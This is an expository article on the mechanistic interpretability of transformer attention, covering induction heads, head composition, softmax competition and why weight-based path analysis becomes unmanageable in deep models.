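A single layer of reasonable size isn't enough for this. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that for one layer to solve the task, the product of the number of heads, the embedding width and the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed width are enough, and the precision need only grow with the logarithm of the length. Their proof uses a text made up of k pairs of symbols followed by a question mark. The first symbol in each pair is a 0, except in one pair, where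 it is a question mark, and the second is a 0 or 1. The right answer is the bit after the earlier question mark.

In a single layer, what a bit contributes to a head's output depends on the bit, its position and the final question mark, but not on the symbol just before it. All k bits therefore reach the output through the same short summary, which consists of a weighted average and a normalizing constant for each head. The earlier question mark could come before any of the bits, so the summary must contain enough information to recover every one of them, which is at least k bits.

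Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) confirmed experimentally in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the shifted key is what one-layer models lack. They changed the architecture so that each head's key mixed the current token's key with the previous token's, in a proportion learned during training. Ordinary one-layer models improve little at predicting a text beyond its first 50 or so tokens. With mixed keys, they did improve, as deeper models do, and models with two or more layers developed this ability earlier in training than usual.

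### What the 2021 evidence consisted of

Elhage and colleagues looked for composition in a two-layer model by calculating a score for every pair of heads from the weights alone. One first-layer head stood out for its K-composition with several second-layer heads.

To find out what those heads did, the researchers ran the model. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, with some attention on the current token and the token two back. The second-layer heads often attended to earlier copies of the next token. Heads tend to attend to a default token when nothing matches, so the researchers multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position to show how much information the head actually moves.

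One paragraph of a famous book is a weak test, so they also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens from the vocabulary, repeated three times. Ordinary language statistics could not help with this text, yet the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in the earlier copy. Both tests provide evidence from running the model, not from its weights.

They then went back to the weights with two specific predictions. If the heads copy what they attend to, the OV circuit W_U W_OV^h2 W_E should have mostly positive eigenvalues. If they match the current token with the token before the source position, the same should be true of

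W_E^T W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 W_E

which is the K-composition term multiplied out to tokens. When they plotted every head by how positive the two sets of eigenvalues were, all the induction heads fell in the corner where both were strongly positive.

Elhage and colleagues chose these heads for their large K-composition, so they considered whether the check was circular. It isn't, because a large norm doesn't make eigenvalues positive, as the variants of the toy case show, and K-composition doesn't require the OV circuit to copy. The check does depend on information from outside these two products. The K-composition term means "the token before the source position" only if h1 attends to the previous token, which they knew from its attention patterns.

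Later experiments tracked the same kind of weight measurement through training. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) used two-layer models with one head per layer and measured how well the directions used by the two heads lined up. The alignment rose sharply just as the model began to generalize to sequences unlike its training data. According to *Induction head poster*, the models had a vocabulary of 64 tokens and trained on texts in which a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice. The harder test used segments of 25 tokens drawn from a different distribution. One of the poster's measures, the average diagonal entry of W_QK^h2 W_OV^h1 after normalization, is close to the toy case, where e1 e1^T has a positive diagonal and e2 e1^T has a diagonal of zeros. Individual diagonal entries depend on the choice of axes, but their sum, the trace, stays the same under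 rotation.

In a larger two-layer model with several heads per layer, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked K-composition scores for two heads that became induction heads. Their scores with first-layer heads other than the previous-token heads dropped in the later stages of training.

### The correction

After publication, Elhage and colleagues found that their diagram of composition scores was wrong. Their software library for efficiently handling products of low-rank matrices swapped AB for BA when computing both eigenvalues and the Frobenius norm, but this shortcut isn't valid for the norm.

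For K-composition, the intended numerator was

‖(W_Q^h2)^T W_K^h2 W_O^h1 W_V^h1‖

and the library computed one of these instead:

‖W_K^h2 W_O^h1 W_V^h1 (W_Q^h2)^T‖ or ‖W_V^h1 (W_Q^h2)^T W_K^h2 W_O^h1‖

Both mistaken versions multiply the earlier head's W_V by the later head's W_Q. The result is large only if the later head's keys read what the earlier head writes, which is K-composition, and the later head's queries also read from the same directions as the earlier head's values.

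An induction head also satisfies the second condition, because the previous-token head copies a token's identity and the induction head's query matches on token identity. In the original toy case, the intended and mistaken numerators both equal 1. If W_QK = e2 e3^T instead, the heads still compose, but the later one matches B with A, and the intended numerator is 1 while the mistaken one is 0. The library had accidentally computed something like an induction detector, which filtered out most other composition.

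The bug affected only that one diagram. In the corrected version, the K-composition between the previous-token head and the induction heads was as important as before, and the eigenvalue results did not change. But the corrected diagram showed more composition than the paper had first reported, so the paper's claim that only one first-layer head took part in significant composition no longer held. Most notably, two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues had already seen, in other models, induction heads that match on more than one preceding token.

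### How much the simple account explains

The weights show that a previous-token head feeds an induction head and that the link has the right sign, but not how much of the induction head's behavior depends on that link. A forum post, *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, tested this on another two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer and two induction heads.

In causal scrubbing, a researcher states which inputs to a component matter, replaces all the others with their values on an unrelated text, and checks whether the model still predicts well. The experiment used contexts ending in tokens for which induction is often useful. Replacing the whole output of the two induction heads with their output on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table gives the percentage of this increase that each account recovered, first when the experimenters restricted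 the queries, keys or values alone, and then all three together.

| What the induction heads read, according to the account | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings for queries and values, the previous-token head for keys | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
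| Also the actual patterns of the previous-token head and three "same-token" heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but with the "same-token" heads treated as if they attended only to the current token when forming queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The textbook account, in the first row, recovered only about a third of the loss. It did worst on the queries, which depend heavily on first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token. Every copy of a token has the same embedding, so such a head writes about the same vector wherever the copy is. In effect, it gives the current token a second embedding, W_OV W_E, added to W_E. A weight analysis that multiplies W_QK^h2 by W_E alone leaves out that second embedding. Including it would be easy, but only for someone who already knows where those first-layer heads attend.

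### The same behavior from different weights

Induction heads can use Q-composition instead of K-composition, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of this in GPT-2. In this mechanism, the earlier head attends from the current token to a previous copy of the same token and retrieves that copy's position. The later head reads the position into its query, shifts it forward by one, and attends to the token there. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) compares the two mechanisms. The earlier head in K-composition is a previous-token head that passes on a token's identity, while Q-composition uses a duplicate-token head that passes on a position.

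The second mechanism needs positions in the residual stream, where an OV circuit can read them. GPT-2 puts them there, but the models in the 2021 paper used positions only in queries and keys, so their heads couldn't copy a position to another token. *induction heads illustrated* notes that a transformer might recompute positions and use this mechanism anyway, though its author knew of no evidence that this happens.

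A search for strong K-composition and positive eigenvalues could therefore miss a head that behaves exactly like an induction head. Olsson and colleagues dropped this weight-based test, which they found much more complicated to apply in large models, for their study of 34 transformers, many with MLP layers. They defined an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

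## Why does one set of attention weights act differently on different inputs?

In a single head, the vector x_j at a source position reaches the query position i as A_ij W_OV x_j. The matrix that connects the two positions, their effective weight, is therefore

A_ij(x) W_OV

where x stands for all the vectors that the head reads. W_OV stays the same after training, but the head computes A_ij again for every text.

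Since A_ij is a single number between 0 and 1, the text can change the size of one head's contribution from x_j but not its direction. In a layer with several heads, the text can also change the direction, because the total effective weight from j to i is Σ_h A^h_ij W_OV^h, a different mixture of the same matrices for each text and each pair of positions.

Some heads have attention patterns that barely vary with the input. If a head always attends to the previous token, A_ij is 1 for j = i − 1 and 0 elsewhere, so its effective weights are as constant as W_OV. Elhage and colleagues note that a set of heads with fixed patterns like this, one for each relative position, is exactly a convolution, which image networks use to apply the same weights at every location. Weight-based analysis is harder for heads whose patterns depend on what the tokens are.

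### Freezing the pattern

One way to avoid this difficulty is to run the model twice on the same text. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of recomputing them from the queries and keys. With the patterns frozen, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of its tokens, apart from normalization. In a one-layer model, swapping the token at position j changes the logits at position i by A_ij times the difference between two columns of each head's OV circuit, summed over the heads.

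Elhage and colleagues held attention patterns fixed in the ablation that showed how little virtual attention heads mattered in their two-layer model. They recorded the patterns, then ran the model again with those patterns while keeping every head's output out of the residual stream, which left only the direct path. They saved what each head would have written and added these outputs in the next run, which included the paths through one head. Another round added the paths through two heads. The drop in loss from one run to the next measured what paths of each length contributed. Because the patterns never changed, the experiment tested V-composition but not Q- or K-composition.

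Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended the idea to complete language models, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, by also freezing the normalization factors and part of each MLP layer's non-linear function. This gives one matrix per input token. At 32-bit precision, multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the results reproduces the model's final vector with an error about a millionth of its size. But the matrices are different for every input, and those computed for one input don't reproduce the output even for nearby inputs. When Llama 3.2 3B generated "The 2019-2020 season" from only a start-of-text token, that token's matrix changed as the text grew. Golden froze several components at once, so attention isn't the only cause of these changes.

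An exact linear map for one input explains little by itself, because one always exists for a non-zero input. For any non-zero input vector x and output y, the matrix y x^T / (x^T x) maps x to y, whatever computation produced y. Golden's matrices are more informative because they come from the model's own weights and recorded values, but the recorded values can't be obtained from the weights alone.

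Freezing attention patterns also hides why they arose. In the "Dursley" example, an induction head at the second "urs" attends to "ley" and copies it. With frozen patterns, the calculation correctly traces the higher logit to the earlier "ley", but it attributes none of the increase to the first "urs", which directed attention there by affecting only the key. Replacing the first "urs" with another token would probably make the real head lose its match, but the frozen model would still copy "ley".

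Gradients can also understate a token's effect on the attention pattern. The derivative of an attention weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A), which is 0.25 when A is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when A is 0.99. Elhage and colleagues warn that when an induction head attends almost entirely to one token, a gradient-based method may therefore assign little importance to the token that produced the match. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) make the related criticism that earlier work tracing connections between features took the observed attention pattern as given.

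Explaining the attention pattern itself requires looking at both the scores and the softmax, because each makes the pattern depend on the input in a different way.

### The query changes what a key is worth

The score x_q^T W_QK x_k is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the source vector x_k for a fixed query vector x_q, and vice versa. It equals (W_QK^T x_q)^T x_k, so each query vector produces its own list of weights, W_QK^T x_q, which the head applies to every source.

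Suppose a direction k in the residual stream marks names, and that a head has

W_QK = a k^T − b k^T

where a and b are two perpendicular directions that a query vector may contain, and all three have length 1. Ignoring the division by √d_head, a query equal to a gives a name a score of 1, and a query equal to b gives it −1. A query containing both in equal amounts gives it 0. There is no answer to how strongly this head attends to names until one knows the query.

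In the first layer, if we ignore position, each head has one query vector per vocabulary entry, so its QK circuit gives the attention score for every pair of tokens. In later layers, the query also depends on what earlier heads wrote, so the same current token can produce many different queries.

### Sources compete for attention

Even if every score stays the same, the attention weights can change. Suppose two source tokens have scores of ln 3 and 0. Their exponentials are 3 and 1, so the softmax gives them 3/4 and 1/4 of the attention. Now add a third token with a score of ln 12:

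| Source | Score | Exponential | Attention with two sources | Attention with three sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ln 3 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Third | ln 12 | 12 | | 12/16 |

The first token's share of attention falls from 3/4 to 3/16, although neither its score nor any weight in the model has changed. If full attention to the first token adds 4 to the logit of "mind", its contribution to that logit falls from 3 to 0.75. The third token could cause this drop even if it added nothing to the head's output itself.

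Friedman and colleagues found this kind of competition in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention head and looked for simple rules that predict when a feature is active. One first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, when the head attends from "com" back to "://". It isn't active for "http://twitter.com". From "com", the attention score per unit of feature activation is 0.079 for "://" and 0.097 for "twitter", so "twitter" draws attention away from "://". The direct effect of "twitter" on the feature is close to zero (−0.007, against 0.119 for "://"), so nearly all of the suppression comes from this loss of attention.

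Friedman and colleagues call this an absence rule, because the feature depends on a token not being there. Such a rule is hard to discover by looking only at texts that activate the feature, so they searched the weights for a competing source feature with a higher score and a negative effect on the output. They found one for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, and for more in later layers. To check that the competition was real, they added one to four copies of a competing token to the start of texts that matched a first-layer feature's rule. The feature's average activation fell as they added copies.

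How often this happens in ordinary text is less clear. Only 5 to 25% of examples that matched a rule also contained the competing feature. Friedman and colleagues also report that around 100 skip-trigram rules, joined by "or", describe most features well. But they tested the rules on the examples that activated a feature most strongly and on random texts where it was inactive. Random texts seldom contain near misses such as a Twitter address, so the test would rarely penalize a rule for ignoring competition.

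Competition also determines whether a head responds to the presence of a word or to the number of times it occurs. Suppose the word competes only with the start-of-text token. If the word's score is ln 100 and the start token's is 0, one copy of the word gets 99% of the attention, and further copies make almost no difference. If the scores are swapped, n copies together get n/(n + 100) of the attention, which is 1% for one copy and 9% for ten, so the response is nearly proportional to the count. Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small that tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

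### Are one-layer transformers sets of skip-trigrams?

Elhage and colleagues described a one-layer attention-only transformer as an ensemble of a bigram model and several skip-trigram models, whose tables one can read from the weights. They mentioned in a footnote that the attention pattern depends on every available source token. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that this dependence undermines the description. His example is a language with only four strings:

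| First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Next letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | Q | T |
| A | D | Q | F |
| B | C | Q | F |
| B | D | Q | T |

A set of skip-trigrams adds up one contribution from each earlier letter. Let f be the amount by which the first letter favours T over F, g the same for the second letter, and c the constant contribution of Q. The first and last strings require

f(A) + g(C) + c > 0 and f(B) + g(D) + c > 0

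and the middle two require

f(A) + g(D) + c < 0 and f(B) + g(C) + c < 0

Adding the two inequalities on each line gives the same total, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no set of skip-trigrams can solve the task.

One attention layer with two heads can. These scores and outputs, for attention from Q, are a simplified version of Shlegeris's solution:

| Source | Score in head 1 | Head 1 raises | Score in head 2 | Head 2 raises |
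|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100 | nothing | 100 | nothing |
| B | 100 | nothing | −100 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100 | nothing | −100 | nothing |

If the string starts with A, head 1 attends to C or D and gives the right answer. If it starts with B, head 1 attends almost entirely to B and writes nothing, while head 2 attends to C or D and gives the right answer. Someone who read head 1's tables one entry at a time would find "C … Q T" and "D … Q F", both of which are wrong half the time. The large score for B would look irrelevant because attending to B has no effect on the output.

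A little algebra shows why the example needs two heads. For a single head, the amount by which T beats F has the form N/Z + c, where N is a sum over the source tokens and Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores. Multiplying by Z, as Gross and colleagues did in their proofs, leaves N + cZ, which has the same sign and is a sum with one term per token. Competition inside one head can therefore change how far T is ahead, but T and F still rank as some additive rule would rank them. With two heads, the amount is N1/Z1 + N2/Z2 + c. Multiplying by both denominators gives

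N1 Z2 + N2 Z1 + c Z1 Z2

and every product here contains terms for pairs of tokens. Each further head adds another factor, so longer patterns don't rescue the description. Shlegeris notes that for any fixed pattern length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something that patterns of that length can't.

One of the 2021 paper's co-authors replied that this is competition between skip-trigrams, and compared it to proteins. One protein's tendency to bind to another is meaningful even though a third protein with a stronger tendency can block the binding. On this view, the QK entries measure how strongly each skip-trigram competes, but they have to be read with the interactions in mind. The co-author added that "independent skip-trigram models" had meant that the heads are independent of each other, not that the skip-trigrams within a head are, but admitted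 not having realized that competition could produce behavior like that in the example. Another researcher agreed that one-layer models clearly do more than add up skip-trigrams. For instance, a head could give lower scores to more distant tokens, or use certain words to detect the kind of text it is in.

Both sides accept that the tables and the softmax together give the model's exact output. But Shlegeris objects to the claim that every parameter is "contextualized and understandable", because he thinks this requires being able to say what a parameter does without consulting the others. In his example, the score for B makes sense only next to the scores for C and D. This is a fair objection to reading the tables entry by entry, but a weaker one to analyzing a head's scores together, as the compact proofs for the largest-number task did.

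There is little evidence on how much competition matters in trained one-layer language models. Shlegeris mentioned an informal attempt to measure it, in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described the model only moderately well.

Adhikari, building on Shlegeris's work, gives a small trained example. In the symbolic IOI task, the model predicts from a marker that follows the three names, so the query token is always the same. One head of the one-layer model attended to the third name and also, on average, to whichever of the first two names the third did not repeat. With no earlier layer, the scores of the first two names can't depend on the third, so the third can change how much attention they get only through the softmax. It takes more attention from both when it repeats a high-scoring name than when it repeats a low-scoring one. Averaged over all names, the earlier name that isn't repeated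 therefore keeps more attention than the one that is.

Adhikari's claim that skip-trigrams can't solve the IOI task holds only if they ignore position. Suppose each of the first two names adds 2 to its own logit and the third subtracts 1 from its own. The repeated name then gets 1, the other name 2 and absent names 0. Addition alone gives the right answer, so the task doesn't require the competition seen in the trained model.

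### What a single QK entry can't tell

QK entries can be compared only within a row. Adding a constant c to every entry in a row multiplies every exponential by e^c, which cancels in the softmax and leaves the attention unchanged. A proof in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) relies on this to set the largest score to zero. A source with a score of 10 in one row may get less attention than a source with a score of 2 in another. If a text has two sources and both score 10 from one current token, each gets half the attention. If they score 2 and 0 from another, the first gets 88%.

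Elhage and colleagues displayed examples of skip-trigrams by choosing a source token and listing the current tokens with the largest QK entries. They acknowledge the problem that this compares scores across queries, since each query's scores can include an arbitrary constant that doesn't affect its attention. Subtracting each query's average score would remove the constant, but that average covers the whole vocabulary, while the softmax covers only the tokens in the text, so thousands of words that never appear near a query could shift its average.

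A large entry may also never matter because the two tokens never occur together. The QK circuit doesn't record which pairs occur. Because the circuit is low-rank, training can't set each entry separately, so an entry for a pair absent from the training data is a by-product of fitting others and may be large by accident. Conversely, an entry that matters may look useless. Shlegeris imagines a head that suggests related nouns in news articles but, in computer code, attends to Python keywords and writes nothing. Its noun entries would look like general associations, and its keyword entries would look useless. He doesn't claim that such a head exists, only that one can't rule it out from the noun entries.

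Shlegeris concludes that interpretability has to take the distribution of texts into account. The same co-author agreed that running a model on data is very helpful, but defended the full table of protein binding strengths. A list of which proteins block which others in practice is shorter, but it could fail in unusual conditions, where a safety researcher most needs to know what a model will do. One can also derive the list from the table by specifying which proteins are present, but can't recover the table from the list. For attention, this favours keeping all the scores and adding information about the texts as a separate step.

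### Isn't every non-linear network like this?

Ordinary neurons also have effective weights that depend on the input. A neuron that computes ReLU(w^T x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, has effective weights w when w^T x is positive and zero otherwise. One could therefore object that attention adds nothing new.

The ReLU gate is much simpler to follow, though. It depends on one vector at one position, and a single row of W_in determines when it opens. The gate is also either open or closed. With w = (2, −1), the inputs (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.9) both open it, so they have the same effective weights. A layer of n such neurons has at most 2^n different linear maps, and Golden notes that similar inputs may share one. An attention weight doesn't stay constant over a region of inputs in this way. In the example with two sources, raising the first score from ln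 3 to ln 3.3 raises the first source's weight from 75% to about 77%, and a change in the query or in any source can have a similar effect.

A neuron's gate also depends on the same quantity it lets through, w^T x. In attention, W_OV determines what moves from x_j, while how much moves depends on W_QK, the query and all the other sources. A token that contributes nothing to the output can therefore reduce another token's contribution, as "twitter" does. A ReLU gate can't do this across positions, because an MLP layer works on each position separately.

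The contrast between attention and MLP layers is less sharp in current models. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth function called GELU instead of ReLU, so their effective weights also change gradually. Llama 3's MLP layers multiply two functions of the same vector together, so products of inputs aren't unique to attention. Attention is also easier to deal with in one respect, because a head has one changing number for each pair of positions, which scales a whole matrix. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons at every position, each with its own response. Elhage and colleagues could treat attention as linear once they had the attention patterns, but they saw no way to do the same for GELU layers and expected to have to interpret individual neurons.

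### What the weights do determine

The weights and the text together determine everything the model computes. Before anyone chooses a text, the weights of a single head still determine the following:

| | Known from the weights | Depends on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Score | its exact value for any two given vectors | which vectors occur |
| Attention | the ratio between two sources whose scores are known | the share that each source gets |
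| Output | what the head would write if it attended fully to a given vector | how the head averages these results |

The ratio of the attention given to two sources is e raised to the difference between their scores, however many other sources there are. In the worked example, the first token gets three times as much attention as the second both before and after the third is added.

Weights can also set limits that hold for every text. If all of a query's possible scores lie within ln 12 of each other, no source among 100 can get more than 12/(12 + 99) of the attention, or about 11%. And because a head's output is an average, a head in a one-layer model can't raise the logit of "mind" by more than the largest entry for "mind" in its OV circuit (again leaving normalization aside). In the first layer, where the vectors come straight from tokens and positions, such limits apply directly to text.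 The same rules hold for later heads, but their input vectors depend on the attention patterns of earlier heads.

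## Why does the weight account become unmanageable in deeper, complete models?

In a two-layer attention-only model, one can still write out by hand how a later head depends on earlier ones, but each added layer multiplies the number of terms. The formulas so far also omit the MLP layers and normalization found in complete language models, and the rotary position encoding that many of them use.

### Counting the paths

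In an attention-only model whose attention patterns are frozen at the values recorded on one text, information can pass through any one of the H heads in each layer or skip the layer through the residual stream. That gives 1 + H choices per layer, and (1 + H)^L paths from tokens to logits in a model of L layers. A model with two layers of two heads has 9 paths: the direct path, four through a single head, and four through one head in each layer.

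Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) derived this expansion in *Attention is not all you need*, some months before Elhage and colleagues' work. As with virtual attention heads, each path has a product of attention patterns, which changes with the text, and a fixed product of OV matrices.

The number of paths through exactly l heads is H^l times the number of ways to choose l layers out of L. These are the counts for 12 layers of 12 heads, the dimensions of GPT-2 small:

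| Heads on the path | Number of paths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 9,504 |
| 3 | 380,160 |
| 4 to 10 | about 5.5 trillion |
| 11 or 12 | about 17.8 trillion |
| Total | about 23.3 trillion (2.3 × 10^13) |

Each path has its own table of 2.5 billion entries. The same growth in the number of paths affects researchers who trace connections between features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) avoids it by inserting intermediate features at every layer, so no connection passes through a chain of heads.

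Most of the long paths may contribute very little. Each attention pattern takes averages over positions, and repeated averaging makes positions more alike. As they become more alike, the patterns computed from them also differ less from one query to the next, which speeds up the process. Dong and colleagues proved that, in a stack of attention layers with no residual connections or MLP layers, differences between positions can shrink roughly as a cube at every layer once they are small enough. In suitable units, a difference of 0.5 would become 0.125 after one layer and 0.002 after two. (The proof lets every position attend to every other, which GPT-style models don't allow.)

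They also trained three small models, with six layers and two or three heads per layer, to memorize random labels, sort letters, and find which points lie on the outer boundary of a set. They then made predictions from randomly sampled paths of a single length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 on the three tasks, while longer paths did little better than guessing.

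This gives some support for ignoring long paths, but the test has two weaknesses. A long path that corrects the output of a short one would look useless by itself. Also, the attention pattern on a short path comes from the whole network, so a path through one head in layer 6 may depend on everything the first five layers did.

### Patterns inside patterns

Explaining an attention pattern, rather than just recording it, requires expanding the attention score. For a head in the last layer, the query-side and key-side vectors are each a sum over (1 + H)^(L−1) paths. The score is bilinear in these vectors, so it has one term for every pair of a query path and a key path. With a single earlier head, this gives the four terms of the two-layer case. With 12 heads per layer, a score in the second layer has 169 terms, one in the third has 28,561, and one in the twelfth has about 3.2 × 10^24.

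These terms also contain the patterns of earlier heads. Suppose a third-layer head h3 reads the output of a second-layer head h2 into its query and the output of a first-layer head h1 into its key. If both earlier heads read only embeddings, written here as u, one term of its score (before division by √d_head) is

Σ_a Σ_b A^h2_ia A^h1_jb u_a^T (W_OV^h2)^T W_QK^h3 W_OV^h1 u_b

The product of three matrices in the middle is fixed, but A^h2_ia is the softmax of a score with 169 terms. Many of those terms contain first-layer patterns, which are themselves softmaxes of scores between tokens. The formula must be expanded down to these first-layer scores before it depends only on the weights and the tokens. Replacing every recorded pattern in a 12-layer model this way would require softmaxes nested up to 12 deep.

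### What if there were no softmax?

The softmax makes this nesting awkward because the exponential of a sum isn't the sum of the exponentials, so the terms of a score don't stay separate. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024), in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention*, studied a simpler form of attention that uses the raw scores as weights. The output of one head at position i is then

y_i = Σ_j (x_i^T W_QK x_j) W_OV x_j

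Each term multiplies three input vectors together, so the output is a cubic polynomial in the input. A second layer multiplies three of these cubic outputs together, which gives degree 9. L layers give degree 3^L, which is 531,441 for 12 layers. The networks in the study have no residual connections. Adding them would leave the highest possible degree unchanged but introduce many terms of lower degree.

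The second layer's score shows how the products build up. With one head per layer, it is

y_i^T W_QK2 y_j = Σ_a Σ_b (x_i^T W_QK1 x_a) (x_a^T M x_b) (x_j^T W_QK1 x_b)

where M = W_OV1^T W_QK2 W_OV1. The first and last brackets are first-layer scores. The matrix M is the one that appeared earlier when a first-layer head fed both the query and the key of a later head.

Every term in this sum uses the same few matrices. Henry and colleagues showed that a network of this kind with L layers depends on only L + 1 matrix products, one for each layer's scores and one for all the OV matrices together. The number of matrices to read therefore grows slowly, but the many ways they combine make the model hard to analyze. Each term of the full output requires choosing (3^L − 1)/2 source positions, which is 4 for two layers and 13 for three. If a text has 100 tokens and each position can attend to all of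 them, the output at one position has 10^8 terms with two layers and 10^26 with three.

A computer running the model never has to list these terms, because it finishes the sums in one layer before starting the next. But someone who wants to know which combination of tokens produced an answer would have to search through the terms.

### Measuring paths in groups

If there are too many paths to inspect, one can still measure them in groups. Elhage and colleagues did this in the ablation of virtual attention heads described earlier, which they call term importance analysis. Take one head in each of two layers, h1 and h2, and let e be the embeddings. Write h(x) for what a head writes when it reads x with its attention pattern frozen. The procedure is:

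1. Run the model normally and record both attention patterns.
2. Run it with the recorded patterns, but keep the heads' outputs out of the residual stream. The logits now come from e alone. Record the loss and save what the heads would have written, h1(e) and h2(e).
3. Run it again, adding the saved outputs to the stream, which ends as e + h1(e) + h2(e). Record the loss. Because h2 now reads e + h1(e), it would write h2(e) + h2(h1(e)), so save that.
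4. Run it once more with the new saved outputs. The stream ends as e + h1(e) + h2(e) + h2(h1(e)), the same as in the full model. Record the loss.

If the three losses were 7.0, 4.2 and 4.1, for example, the single heads would account for a drop of 2.8 and the virtual head for 0.1. A 12-layer model needs only 13 such measurements after the first run, instead of 23 trillion. But each measurement gives only a group total, so it can't show which of the 9,504 two-head paths mattered. The total also depends on the order in which the groups are added, because the same paths might reduce the loss by a different amount if they came before the others.

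Elhage and colleagues found that virtual heads added little in their two-layer model, so they divided the single-head paths by layer and concluded that the second-layer heads should be studied most closely.

A model could depend heavily on Q- and K-composition even if its virtual heads appear to have little effect. Suppose h2 is an induction head and h1 is the previous-token head that supplies its keys. From step 2 onwards, h2 uses its attention pattern from the full model, so it already attends to the right token. It could find that token only by using h1's output, but the analysis attributes the resulting drop in loss to h2 alone. Elhage and colleagues suggest that variants of the procedure could isolate Q- and K-composition.

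They also expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, because the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of depth, while the number of heads grows only in proportion to depth. An ordinary head may also be wasteful for small jobs, such as passing on the tense of a text, since it has one attention pattern and perhaps 64 dimensions.

### MLP layers stop the expansion

Attention accounts for only about a third of a standard transformer's parameters. In each layer, the Q, K, V and O matrices of all the heads together have 4 × d_model² entries. The two MLP matrices have 8 × d_model², because there are four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that the share one can understand without the MLP layers must be even smaller, because many heads interact with those layers.

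Path expansion works because a linear map applied to a sum gives the sum of its results on each part. Neurons don't have this property. Suppose a neuron that replaces negative inputs with zero receives 3 from the token's embedding and −2 from an attention head. It outputs 1, but computing the two paths separately would give 3 and 0, which add up to 3. There is no single right way to divide the actual output between the two paths.

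The expansion still works up to a neuron's input and again from its output. In a model with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, W_in W_E gives the effect of each current token on each neuron's input, and W_in W_OV W_E gives the effect of each token that a head attends to. After the last MLP layer, W_U W_out gives each neuron's effect on the logits, apart from normalization. Elhage and colleagues expected to have to interpret individual neurons, and with that approach every path ends at a neuron and a new one begins there.

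A deep model has a very large number of connections between neurons. GPT-2 small has 12 MLP layers of 3,072 neurons each, 36,864 in total. Multiplying one layer's W_in by an earlier layer's W_out gives a direct weight for each pair of neurons in the two layers, which comes to about 620 million weights across all pairs of layers. Information can also pass between neurons through the attention heads between them. And the weights are useful only if the neurons are interpretable. Elhage and colleagues had little success in finding interpretable neurons, except about 5% of the way through a model, where neurons often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

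Another approach is to approximate the non-linear functions with truncated Taylor series. Near a chosen point, such a series replaces a smooth function with a polynomial made from its value, its slope and perhaps a few further terms. This polynomial can be expanded like any other. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, generalize this idea to split a model's computation into paths without any data or training. They use it to extract n-gram statistics (which short sequences of tokens the model favors) directly from a large language model. Their expansion handles the non-linear functions, but the number of paths still grows exponentially or faster with depth. A truncated series also generally becomes less accurate further from the chosen point.

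### Rotary encoding needs more tables

Rotary position encoding makes a head's QK matrix depend on the distance between two tokens, but this dependence follows a fixed rule. The encoding groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to position. Let (q1, q2) and (k1, k2) be one pair of coordinates in a query and a key before rotation, and let the angle between them change by θ for each token of distance. At distance Δ, this pair adds the following to the score, before division by √d_head:

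cos(θΔ) (q1 k1 + q2 k2) + sin(θΔ) (q2 k1 − q1 k2)

Reversing the direction of rotation changes the sign of the second part. Neither bracket depends on distance, and each is a fixed bilinear function of the residual vectors. A head of width 64 has 32 pairs of coordinates, so its QK matrix at any distance can be computed from 64 fixed matrices and a known rule for combining them.

Rotary encoding therefore folds into the weights exactly, but two tokens then have a curve of scores over distance instead of a single score. If θ is 30 degrees and the query and key coordinates are both (1, 0), the pair adds 1 to the score at distance 0, nothing at distance 3, and −1 at distance 6. A K-composition score computed from one QK matrix likewise holds for only one distance. Kamath and colleagues note that the residual stream doesn't contain the positional information that rotary encoding adds to attention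 scores, so the features in the stream alone can't fully explain a score.

### Normalization connects every component to every other

One can fold all of normalization into the neighboring weights except the division by a vector's standard deviation, σ. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which omits the mean subtraction but keeps a similar division.

For a single text, the division in layer normalization is harmless because it multiplies a whole vector by one number, which one can move past the matrices in a path. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat it as a variable reweighting of all the paths through that point. They add that this makes it hard to compare paths through different sets of layers, such as two virtual heads built from heads in different layers.

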